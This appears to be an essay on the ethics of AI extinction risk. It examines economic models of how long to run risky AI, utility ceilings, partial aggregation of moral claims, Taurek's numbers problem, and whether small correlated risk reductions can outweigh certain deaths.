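The economist Charles Jones puts the ceiling on how much each person can benefit from being rich. His paper *The AI Dilemma* (2024) is about an imaginary planner who must choose how long to run an advanced AI to maximise total welfare. While the AI runs, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, but each year brings a 1 per cent risk that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(0.1T), and the chance of survival has fallen to e^(−0.01T).

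A person who consumes c gets a yearly benefit of

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ) if γ is above 1

u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1

Being dead counts as zero. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster, and ū is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive. Jones chooses ū to match estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If today's consumption is 1, the three cases he calculates are

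- u(c) = 6 + ln c for γ = 1 (log utility), which has no ceiling
- u(c) = 7 − 1/c for γ = 2, with a ceiling of 7
- u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for γ = 3, with a ceiling of 6.5

In all three cases, a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent at a 1 per cent risk of death, so it is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below 10. The ratio rises as people grow richer, because extra money adds less to their wellbeing while death still takes all of it away. With log utility, it reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today, whereas with γ = 2 they need to consume only 57 per cent more.

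| Benefit from consumption | Years the planner runs the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, no ceiling | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| γ = 2, ceiling of 7 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3, ceiling of 6.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The ceiling makes the planner more cautious because it limits what people can gain without reducing what they can lose. When γ = 2, unlimited wealth can raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, while extinction reduces it from 6 to 0. The results also depend heavily on the risk, and Jones says he made up the values he uses for it. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner never starts the AI in any of the three cases.

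In a second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole risk of extinction comes at once. The economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept. Its first row uses γ = 1.01, which is almost log utility.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
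| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With log utility, the planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. When γ = 2, the planner would accept a risk of at most one in seven if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain without the danger, which lowers the acceptable risk to one in fourteen.

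In *The Economics of p(doom)* (p(doom) is a common shorthand for the probability of a catastrophe from AI), Growiec and Prettner (2025) extend this approach to several ways AI might take control. They also find that the planner will accept a substantial risk of extinction only if there is no ceiling on the benefit of consumption. Most estimates of γ based on people's choices about their own money are above 1, which implies a ceiling. But Growiec and Prettner warn that these estimates may not show how much risk humanity should take with its survival.

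Population size has no effect on Jones's results. Everyone shares in the growth and everyone would die in the disaster, so the population appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. His planner would accept the same risk for eight thousand people as for eight billion, although extinction would still be a million times as bad for the larger population. The model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people would not treat these alike, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

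### When AI also lengthens life

If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the acceptable risk of extinction when γ = 3 rises from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent (last column of the second table). The ceiling applies to how good a year can be, not to how many years people live, so it doesn't limit this benefit.

Almost all of the increase comes from longer life. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 per cent a year, and the 1 per cent death rate brings the total discount rate to 2 per cent. A steady benefit of 1 a year is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. If the death rate falls to 0.5 per cent, the same benefit is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. A 25 per cent risk of losing everything would reduce the expected value from 67 to 50, so the planner would accept a risk of nearly 25 per cent even if AI made nobody richer.

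Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He considers only people who are already alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. AI far more capable than humans might reduce their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching such a system immediately and never launching it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

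(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. In Bostrom's other models, people can wait while AI becomes safer, and in many of them a short delay is best.

Bostrom's simplest calculation values the thousandth year of life as highly as the first. He acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. In his later models, additional years are therefore worth slightly less, but their total value has no ceiling. If t more years are instead worth t/(t + 100), as for the dying person with the ticket, 40 years are worth 0.29 and 1,400 years 0.93. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 to 69 per cent. That is still enormous, but a ceiling on the value of a long life makes people more cautious in the same way as a ceiling on the value of wealth does.

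### What a ceiling does to the case against extinction

Suppose a policy would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, it saves 8,000 of the people now alive. If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, and each counts as much as a present one, the policy is worth about 10 billion lives. Now suppose the future, however large, is worth at most ten times the present population, or 80 billion lives. The policy is then worth at most 88,000 lives. A health programme certain to save 100,000 people would be worth less than the policy without the ceiling, but more with it.

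That is a large reduction, and it gives someone who cares more about present needs than about remote generations a respectable reason for doing so. But it does not make the deaths of the eight billion people alive now any less bad. Treating their deaths as hardly worse than a much smaller disaster would require a ceiling on the badness of deaths, which has much worse implications. Suppose that d billion deaths have a badness of d/(d + 0.001), so that a million deaths are already half as bad as any number of deaths could be. A billion deaths then score 0.9990 and eight billion score 0.9999. A government that used this formula would prefer a 9.99 per cent chance that everyone dies to a 10 per cent chance that a billion people die. Beckstead and Thomas consider limits on how bad things can get even less plausible than limits on how good they can get.

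A ceiling on the value of a vast future also makes it less attractive to risk extinction to get one. Without a ceiling, the 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly ideal future is better than a guaranteed happy civilisation in our solar system. If that civilisation is worth 80 per cent of the ceiling, the guarantee is far better than the gamble. A government that accepts such a ceiling may have reason to spend less on preventing extinction and more on hospitals, but it also has more reason to stop an AI company from risking everyone's life in the hope of settling the galaxies.

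## When may many claims be added up against one?

Someone can reject both a flattening curve and a ceiling on value and still deny that different people's losses add up. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes an unconscious man lying on a railway track. A bystander can save him by pulling a lever to stop an approaching driverless train, but this would make all the passengers late. It seems clear that she should pull it, however many passengers there are. Yet if an hour's delay is a tenth as bad as losing an hour of life, and the man has 40 years left, delaying four million passengers by an hour does more harm in total than his death.

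T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known case of this kind. A technician at a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

The man on the track and the passengers each have a moral claim to help, and the strength of each claim depends on what that person stands to lose. According to full aggregation, one should always add claims up, so one should let the train run the man over if it carries enough passengers. According to partial aggregation, one may add up weaker claims against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. The philosopher John Taurek held that numbers never count in themselves, even when everyone stands to lose the same thing.

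### Which claims are close enough?

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) set out the most influential form of partial aggregation, a five-step view he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims.

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
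4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. One should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, tests whether a weaker claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one by asking what the person with the weaker claim could permissibly do. Someone who can either save themselves from paraplegia or cure a stranger's fatal illness may save themselves, because morality lets people give their own interests some extra weight. Claims to avoid paraplegia are therefore relevant to a claim to be saved from death, and can be added up against it. Claims to avoid a headache are not relevant, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

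Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from losing a leg 20, and a claim to be saved from a headache 0.01. As a stand-in for Voorhoeve's test, we can count a claim as relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A health service can afford only one of three programmes.

| Programme | Total of all claims | Total of relevant claims |
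|---|---|---|
| Save one person's life | 100 | 100 |
| Save eight people from losing a leg | 160 | 160 |
| Spare a million people a headache | 10,000 | 0 |

Full aggregation favours preventing the headaches, and partial aggregation favours saving the legs. A rule that always favours the strongest single claim would require saving the life, even if a million people were about to lose a leg. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) gives an example that makes such a rule hard to accept, in which it requires saving one person from breaking both legs rather than a million people from breaking one leg each.

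Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Sixty-four per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Thirty-one per cent said neither could, and 4 per cent said both could. He warns that people with an interest in the problem were probably overrepresented.

### Why stop adding?

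One reason not to add up small losses is the separateness of persons. When four million passengers each lose an hour, no one loses four million hours, whereas the man on the track loses the rest of his life. Another reason, according to the philosopher Frances Kamm, is that it is disrespectful to someone who is about to die even to weigh other people's trivial losses against their life.

The argument from separateness seems to prove too much. No single person loses all eight legs, so it appears to rule out adding up lost legs as well as headaches. Voorhoeve accepts that the argument supports that conclusion, but he thinks morality also requires giving each person's wellbeing equal weight, which favours adding. He offers partial aggregation as a compromise. John Halstead objected that one could invent many compromises to fit the verdicts people want. Voorhoeve replies that his depends on a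 distinction that matters independently, between losses that people may prioritise avoiding over saving a stranger's life and losses that they may not. He also thinks that firm judgments about cases can legitimately support a principle that explains them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to Voorhoeve's view on practical grounds: every public health system treats minor ailments while some patients with deadly ones go untreated. Voorhoeve answers that a few minor ailments turn dangerous, and that taxpayers may contribute more to a system that also covers small complaints. He adds that the public was outraged when Oregon officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness in 1990 and put capping teeth above treating deadly appendicitis. The outrage is only weak evidence for his view, because people who believed in adding up all claims would also have been outraged if they thought the officials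 had overrated the benefit of capping teeth.

### Islands, lifeboats and hospital wards

The oldest objection is that partial aggregation can produce circular rankings. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, imagines a ship with medicine that three islands need. Without it, one person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Suppose lost fingers are relevant to lost arms, and lost arms to deaths, but lost fingers are not relevant to deaths. If the larger groups' claims also add up to more, the captain should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

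When the captain can reach any of the three islands, Voorhoeve's rule requires him to ignore the fingers and sail to B. If no one were dying on A, he would have to sail to C instead. Critics, including Derek Parfit, found it strange that a person the captain won't save should determine which of the other islands gets help.

Voorhoeve compares this with a promise. A woman with a spare room may keep it empty rather than take in an asylum seeker. If an old friend to whom she once promised the room then asks to stay, she may no longer keep it empty, but she may give it to the asylum seeker because that does so much good. The friend's request rules out keeping the room empty even if the friend doesn't get the room. Similarly, the dying person's claim rules out saving fingers but doesn't rule out saving arms. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, thinks one should instead judge relevance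 separately for each pair of options, and argues that Voorhoeve's method goes wrong in other cases.

In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) finds the replies about cycles convincing but describes cases that they don't cover. In one, a lifeboat is heading to 100 people who face a mild impairment instead of ten who face a severe one. The crew then learn that someone among the 100 is dying. Under limited aggregation, mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death, so the mild impairments no longer count. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, so the crew should turn back to save the ten. Respect for the dying person can't justify turning back, because it leaves that person to die.

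One can avoid this result by comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the opposing side. But suppose ten severe impairments only just outweigh one death. One person with a mild impairment now joins the dying person, and a billion people with the same impairment join the ten. The billion claims don't count because they are too weak compared with a death, but the single one does because the strongest claim against it is a severe impairment. It can therefore tip the decision in favour of the dying person's group.

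Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, develops Tomlin's argument into a dilemma for every form of partial aggregation, and concludes that one should add up all claims. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, uses an example of two hospital wards to explain the problem. Suppose that in one ward the hospital should save five patients from losing a limb rather than one from dying, and in the other it should save a thousand from losing a finger rather than a hundred from paraplegia. If the wards merge, the hospital must save either the dying patient and the hundred facing paraplegia, or the five and the thousand.

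If the hospital had to choose between saving a dying patient and saving a thousand people from each losing a finger, it should save the patient. It would be absurd if that changed when a hundred people facing paraplegia were added to the patient's side and only five people facing the loss of a limb were added to the other. So it seems wrong to save the five and the thousand. But if the hospital saves the dying patient and the hundred, two groups that would lose when considered separately win when combined.

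Hart accepts this and argues that anyone who holds a partial view must too. When the wards merge, the hospital can compare the lost limbs with paraplegia, which is closer to them in severity than death is. A hundred cases of paraplegia easily outweigh five lost limbs. Nothing is then left to outweigh the death, so the fingers no longer count. Hart points out that a football team can win even if each of its players is worse than his opposite number, because the result depends on how the players combine. The reply is coherent, but it means that merging two budgets can change whom a hospital saves even though no patient's condition has changed.

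Horton has also described sequences of choices in which partial aggregation seems to go wrong. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that these cases rely on doubtful principles about how a person's choices at different times should fit together.

### When everyone stands to lose a life

All these puzzles mix harms of different severity, and they disappear when everyone involved will die without help. Every claim is then relevant to every other. With the strengths used above, saving 2,000 people satisfies claims worth 200,000, and saving 200,000 people satisfies claims worth 20 million, a hundred times as much. This is exactly what the linear benchmark implies. (Some people have fewer years left than others, but an old person may still put their own life before a young stranger's, so their claim remains relevant.)

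Partial aggregation therefore does not support giving 200,000 deaths about the same weight as 2,000. It can even require people to pay more to save lives than full aggregation would. Suppose a tax of one dollar on each of 50 million households would save one life. The $50 million raised is far more than governments usually spend to save a life, and someone who added up every loss might reject the tax. But no household could justifiably refuse a dollar to save a dying stranger, so partial aggregation favours the tax unless the money could prevent other serious harms instead.

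### Taurek's coin

Only a more radical view could make the number of deaths irrelevant. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines owning a drug that six strangers need to survive. One needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and says he would do the same with fifty people against one. Sanders (1988) rejects this view in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, and applies Taurek's reasoning to a choice between one person and ten billion.

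If David owned the drug, he would surely be allowed to keep it. Taurek argues from this that another owner with no special obligations may take David's side, so nobody has a general duty to save the five. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions the assumption that an outsider's duties must match those of the person at risk. Someone may refuse to give up an arm to save a stranger's life, but it doesn't follow that a third party, who would lose nothing by saving the stranger, may save the arm and let the stranger die. Taurek, however, accepts that the third party may save the arm.

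His other argument begins with a question David might ask if told that five deaths are worse than one: worse for whom? Each of the five would lose only one life, as David would. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's death mainly because of what that person loses, and that loss is no greater when others die too.

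Even Taurek's coin toss doesn't show that 2,000 deaths are as bad as 200,000. If tossing a coin meant that the two outcomes were equally bad, one death would be as bad as five and as bad as fifty, so five deaths would be as bad as fifty. But if the fifty people include the five, saving all fifty rather than only the five is better for 45 people and worse for nobody. Taurek's view must be that some outcomes can't be ranked when different people would die in each. Someone who says that two such rescues are about equally valuable is making a comparison that Taurek rejects.

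*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that it may be right to toss a coin to decide whether to save a group of 1,000,000 or a group of 1,000,001, because the value of giving everyone an equal chance can outweigh one more life. On average, that toss saves half a life fewer than saving the larger group would. A toss between 2,000 people and 200,000 saves 99,000 fewer, which is a very large loss to accept for fairness.

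### Six people and a die

*Save the Five* offers a reason to take numbers into account that doesn't depend on adding up losses. In its example, five people are on a big island and one is on a small island, and a rescue ship can reach only one of the islands. The roll of a die decided who went to the small island, but the rescuers don't know the result. Suppose they consider only one of the six, Alex. Sending the ship to the big island gives him a five in six chance of survival, and sending it to the small island gives him a one in six chance. If nobody else were affected, they should clearly choose the big island.

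Suppose the rescuers can make this choice separately for each of the six. Each time, choosing the bigger island improves one person's chance and changes nobody else's. Choosing it for all six means sending the ship to the bigger island and saving five. Anyone who thinks the rescuers may just as well save the one has to explain which of the six choices they may make differently.

A follower of Taurek could reply that the duty to save the five disappears once the rescuers know who is where. But suppose they learn only that the person on the smaller island comes second in an alphabetical list of the six. It would be odd if this freed them to let five people die, and a full name or a photograph hardly seems a better reason. Detailed knowledge of the six people's lives could perhaps make a difference, but Taurek's view would then apply only when a rescuer knows the people well and has no special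 concern for any of them. It would not apply to rescuing strangers or donating to help people far away.

Taurek allows numbers to influence public policy. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either a large group or a small one from a volcanic island. The ship belongs to the citizens, who could have agreed in advance to save the larger group because that gave each of them the best chance of rescue. If 202,000 people don't know whether they will be in a group of 200,000 or a group of 2,000, this policy gives each a 99 per cent chance, compared with 50 per cent from a coin toss. Taurek adds that people who already know they live at the thinly populated end of the island could reasonably object. His view therefore gives a government less justification for ignoring numbers than it gives the private owner of a drug.

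If AI were certain to kill everyone unless stopped, even a private donor who agreed with Taurek would have little reason to toss a coin between stopping it and curing 2,000 patients of a fatal disease. If the donor chose the cure, the AI would still kill the patients along with everyone else, so they would gain only a little time. Taurek's coin toss is for cases where one group can survive only if another dies, but here nobody survives unless the donor stops the AI.

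Partial aggregation would also count all eight billion deaths. If stopping the AI only made other people's lives less convenient, partial aggregation would give their losses no weight, but if some of them would die of diseases that the AI could have cured, it would count those deaths in full. Later generations are harder to account for, because under Voorhoeve's rule only people with something at stake have claims, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who will never be born loses anything. A theory based on claims might therefore count every death in an extinction but give no weight to the loss of later generations.

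## Can a small chance of everyone's death outweigh a few certain deaths?

If AI were certain to kill everyone unless someone stopped it, partial aggregation would count every death. But real donations and policies only lower the chance of a catastrophe, often by very little, so they make each person only slightly safer. Curran argues that a claim to such a small benefit is too weak to count against the claim of someone who is about to die.

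In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund AI safety research to protect a country of 100 million people. The country faces a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone in it, and the research would halve that risk. Expected deaths would fall from 100 to 50, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation and the treatment saves about ten. Someone who adds up all claims should fund the research, but Curran thinks that anyone who accepts only partial aggregation must treat the patients.

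### Two ways to measure a claim under risk

We can judge a risky act ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by how people fare in the possible outcomes, whoever those people turn out to be.

*Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. Five other people need one dose each as a vaccine. Without it, exactly one of them will develop the disease, but nobody knows which one. If a claim to be saved from certain death has a strength of 100, Bernard's ex ante claim is about 100 and the others have claims of 20 each. Ex post, each side has one claim of about 100, because whoever would fall ill stands to lose as much as Bernard.

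For Arthur, the ex ante claims are very unequal. Each patient has a claim of almost 100. Each citizen's chance of survival would rise by only five in ten million, which gives a claim of 0.00005. That is 200 times weaker than the claim of 0.01 used earlier for being spared a headache. So if headaches don't count against deaths, it is hard to see how the citizens' claims could.

The ex post approach seems more favourable to the research, because it doesn't matter who would die. One method, which Curran takes from the philosopher Bastian Steuwer, lists the claims by rank, from the worst-off person to the best-off. Suppose that each citizen ran a separate risk, as with a rare disease. About 100 people would then die without the research and about 50 with it. There would almost certainly be a 75th death if Arthur treated the patients, and almost certainly not if he funded the research, so the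 75th person has a claim nearly as strong as a patient's. The research would satisfy the equivalent of about 50 such claims, compared with the patients' ten.

But Curran's catastrophe kills either everyone in the country or nobody, so the 75th death, like every other, has a one in a million chance of happening without the research and a one in two million chance with it. So there are 100 million ex post claims, each with the same strength as before, 0.00005.

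| Risks to the citizens | Chance that the research saves anyone | Number saved if it does | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Almost certain | About 50 | 50 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 in 2 million | 100 million | 50 |

Curran thinks this difference matters because of what Arthur could tell the patients. If the risks were independent, he could explain that saving the ten would leave about 50 other people to die. If the risks were correlated, he would be almost sure that nobody else would die if he saved the ten.

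Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, makes the same distinction. One act lowers by 0.001 the chance that a ship with 1,000 people on board will sink. Another gives 1,000 sick people a medicine that lowers each person's independent risk of death by 0.001. Both save one life in expectation, but the first has a 0.001 chance of saving anybody, while the second has a chance of more than 0.6 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

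Moreno thinks numbers never count in themselves, which is closer to Taurek's view than to Voorhoeve's. Numbers can still matter indirectly when risks are independent, because having more people makes it more likely that someone with a strong claim will benefit. Moreno treats AI safety research like the ship case because a misaligned AI would affect all future people at once. Their huge number therefore doesn't make the research more likely to help someone.

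### Crossing the road

A defender of the research could reply that the citizens' claims, however small, are still about death, so they belong in the same category as the patients' claims. Curran answers with a version of Voorhoeve's test, which she calls the sacrifice test: may someone refuse to save a stranger if saving them means running the risk?

In her example, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a fairly dangerous road. No one else can help. He can't see any vehicles, but there is a very small chance that one will appear and kill him. Most people would agree that he must cross. If they are right, a tiny risk of death fails the test, just as a headache does, and the citizens' claims don't count against the patients'.

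Curran notes that some people's intuitions differ in a more abstract case, where someone can save the child only by entering a lottery with a tiny chance of death. She gives more weight to the everyday case. But a larger difficulty is that only Harry takes the risk. Suppose that saving the child required ten million people each to run an independent one in a million risk of death. About ten would die, and it would be very odd to say that they must all agree because none of them could refuse alone. No similar problem arises if ten million people must each accept a headache. A tiny risk of death and a headache both fail the sacrifice test, but large numbers seem to matter only for the risk.

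A purely ex ante theory that uses the test implies that the ten million must all take the risk. Curran can avoid this conclusion by assessing the claims ex post, since about ten actual deaths would then weigh against the child's. Her verdict on AI research therefore depends heavily on the idea that correlated risks are different.

### New Yorkers and Texans

Francis accepts partial aggregation but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his example, a hundred Texans will certainly die without help, while eight million New Yorkers face a one in ten thousand chance of all being killed. We can save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, but not both. Protecting New York saves 800 lives in expectation. The standard ex ante and ex post views both favour saving the Texans, and Francis thinks both are wrong.

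He argues against the ex ante view by imagining a lottery that will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. One can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a one in ten thousand chance of being picked, so the ex ante view implies that one should save Ted and let 800 people die. The implication is worse with larger numbers. If a quintillion people on other planets enter a lottery that will kill a trillion of them, each faces a one in a million risk. The ex ante view then seems to imply that one should save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion lives.

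Some defenders of the ex ante view, including the philosopher Johann Frick, accept that one should save the larger number in such cases. They say that fairness to individuals favours saving Ted, but that other moral reasons can outweigh it. Francis replies that an account of those reasons would also have to explain why headaches don't outweigh a death. A theory that explained both would already be a complete account of partial aggregation, so the ex ante view would be unnecessary.

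His objection to the ex post view concerns the separateness of persons. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. Someone will almost certainly die if the lottery goes ahead, so on the ex post view this is like a case where one person holds all 99 million tickets, and the fingers don't count. But if only one person, Bill, had entered with one ticket, the fingers would clearly count. People drive a friend with a broken finger to hospital even though this exposes pedestrians to a tiny risk of death.

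Bill's risk is the same whether he enters alone or with millions of others. Francis holds that the strength of a person's claim, and its power to exclude other claims, shouldn't depend on how many other people have the same claim. Otherwise we would be combining many people's small claims into a large claim that no individual has, which is what critics of full aggregation object to. So if the fingers count against Bill's claim, they should also count against 99 million claims just like it.

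The same principle settles the original case. If the New Yorkers' claims count against Ted's when a lottery will kill exactly 800 New Yorkers, each of those claims must also count when no other New Yorker is at risk. Each must still count when the risks are correlated, so that either all the New Yorkers die or none do. The New Yorkers' claims are therefore relevant to the Texans', and there are enough of them to outweigh the Texans' claims.

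To make this work, Francis separates three things that the word "strength" usually covers.

| What a claim's strength does | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Adds weight to one side | The expected loss |
| Excludes much weaker claims on the other side | The expected loss |
| Protects the claim from being excluded | The harm the person would suffer if things went badly |

Each New Yorker's claim then has a weight of 0.01, the same as a headache, but unlike a headache it counts against a certain death because the New Yorker might die. The New Yorkers' claims add up to 80,000 and the Texans' to 10,000. In Arthur's case, the citizens' claims add up to 5,000 and the patients' to 1,000, so Arthur should fund the research.

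### The flight path

Curran considers a simpler proposal of this kind, which she credits to Kowalczyk. We would first decide which claims are relevant based on the full harms, and only then discount the claims for probability. The citizens could die, so their claims would count against the patients', and which claims prevail would depend on how many citizens there are.

She objects with the example of a new flight path over a remote island, which would make many flights much shorter but create a tiny chance of a plane falling on the island's only inhabitant. If the islander's claim to avoid death excludes the passengers' claims to convenience before the accident's improbability is considered, the airline is never allowed to use the route. No society could live by such a rule, because almost everything people do puts somebody at slight risk of death.

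This is a good objection to the simple proposal, but not to Francis's view. On that view, the islander's claim can't be excluded, because the islander might die, but whether it excludes other claims depends on the islander's expected loss, which is tiny. The passengers' claims therefore count too, and enough of them can justify the flights.

Francis's view has a problem of its own. Suppose we must choose between letting one randomly chosen Californian be killed and letting everyone in Texas have a migraine. Each Californian's risk of death is small, so on this view the migraines count, and if there are enough of them, we must prevent the migraines and let someone die. Many people who accept partial aggregation do so to avoid verdicts like this.

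Francis replies that people already accept such trade-offs. He estimates that in-flight entertainment systems make up 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, so if the systems cause the same share of those deaths, they kill between 100 and 330 people a year. It isn't obvious that airlines must remove the screens. It would seem much more obvious if making the screens released a chemical that killed a few known people with a rare allergy. The example shows that people react differently to known and unknown victims, though this difference may be a bias.

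Francis's view counts every risk of death, however small, but the number of people alive makes this less reckless than it might seem. With eight billion people, lowering everyone's risk by less than one in eight billion saves less than one life in expectation, so it can't outweigh a single certain death. Much smaller probabilities could do so only if enormous numbers of future people also had claims.

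### Malaria nets and contractualism

Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to each person it affects. In its strict form, it compares people's claims in pairs and never adds them up. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by the philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, applies this theory to charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets.

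The argument has three steps. First, preventing a grave harm to a few people takes priority over preventing trivial harms to many. Second, the same reasoning applies to risks. In one example, Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. Removing Amy's risk saves half a life in expectation and removing the others' risks saves two, but Amy's claim is much stronger than any one of theirs, so she should probably get the help. Third, malaria charities improve some individuals' chances of survival more than attempts to prevent extinction do, so contractualism favours bednets.

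Counting future people doesn't change this conclusion much. Each possible person is very unlikely to exist, so each has only a very weak claim. Curran reaches a similar conclusion even when she assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive today, because present acts have such uncertain effects on the distant future. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, also argues that theories that restrict aggregation conflict with giving priority to the very long-run future.

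One commenter on the Rethink Priorities post objected by imagining a woman called Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless someone spends a billion dollars to cure her. The same money would buy roughly 330 million bednets at $3 each and save tens or even hundreds of thousands of lives in expectation. But nobody who receives a net has nearly as strong an ex ante claim as Mary, so the principle that favours bednets over AI safety also seems to favour Mary over bednets.

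Another commenter described two missiles. One is heading for Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other is certain to kill 1,000 unknown people in large cities. If the cities are big enough, the ex ante view implies that one should stop the missile heading for Bob. Fischer called the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker" and said that every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere. It is reasonable to give contractualism some weight among other theories on that ground, but this flaw affects exactly the kind of choice the post is about.

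A third commenter calculated that a net lowers an average recipient's risk of death by at most 0.6 percentage points, because malaria usually kills less than 0.3 per cent of people a year where AMF works and a net lasts about two years. The reduction might be as much as 15 points for people with weak immune systems, if charities could identify them. The post assumes that efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by one in ten thousand, or 0.01 points, which is a sixtieth of 0.6. But a programme that lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point within the next few decades would do more for each person than an ordinary net does.

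Fischer and his co-author concede that AI safety takes priority over bednets if the risk is high enough and people can reduce it by enough. Fischer still expects bednets to take priority, because he is pessimistic about how much anyone can reduce the risk. Moreno likewise makes an exception for extinction risks that people can do enough about. Contractualists who agree about the theory can therefore still disagree about AI, because they may have different expectations of how much people can reduce the risk.

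### What a donor changes and what a policy changes

Curran's argument depends on how much an act reduces a risk, not on how large the risk is. If the citizens faced a 20 per cent chance of death and Arthur could lower it by only five in ten million, their claims would be just as weak, though she allows that those claims might deserve some extra weight because the citizens are so badly off to begin with. High estimates of the danger from AI therefore don't defeat the argument unless they also mean that people can do much more to reduce that danger.

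This makes the size of the decision matter. Suppose a policy that costs $1 billion would lower everyone's risk of death from AI by one percentage point, and that a $5,000 gift to a hospital would save one child. The policy would save 80 million lives in expectation, while the same money given to the hospital would save 200,000 children. If 200,000 donors paid for the policy and each bought an equal share of the reduction, one gift would lower each person's risk by one in twenty million. That would save 400 lives in expectation, but each donor should give to the hospital instead, because nobody may let a child die to lower their own risk by so little.

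A government with the whole $1 billion faces different claims. Most people would probably say that someone may refuse to run a one in a hundred risk of death to save a stranger. If so, a claim to be one percentage point safer passes the sacrifice test, and eight billion such claims easily outweigh 200,000 deaths. The government should pay for the policy, although every donor should refuse to. (A rule that counts only claims at least a tenth as strong as the strongest would still exclude them, but that figure was a stand-in for the test.)

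Curran's other argument leads to the same conclusion about Arthur's gift but a different one about the government's policy. On her account, the government needs a justification it could give the children's parents, such as that it expected to save other people instead. It could not tell them this, because the policy has a 99 per cent chance of making no difference to whether anyone lives.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers how far this second argument could extend. A volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and a government can either remove the risk or treat Donald, a dying patient far away. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet contractualism appears to favour Donald. Curran agrees that this is very hard to accept. She suggests that governments should justify whole programmes of disaster protection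 together. Some disaster will probably happen eventually, so the programme as a whole will probably save lives, even if no single project is likely to.

That helps with volcanoes but much less with extinction, which can happen only once. Suppose the world's population lives in 800 cities of ten million people, and each city has a separate 1 per cent risk of destruction. A programme that removed all 800 risks would almost certainly save at least one city, so Curran's approach can justify it. If there were instead a single 1 per cent risk that all 800 cities would be destroyed together, removing it would save the same number of lives in expectation, 80 million, but would probably save nobody, so that justification would not apply. It is hard to believe that a government has less reason to remove a risk because the disaster would leave no survivors.

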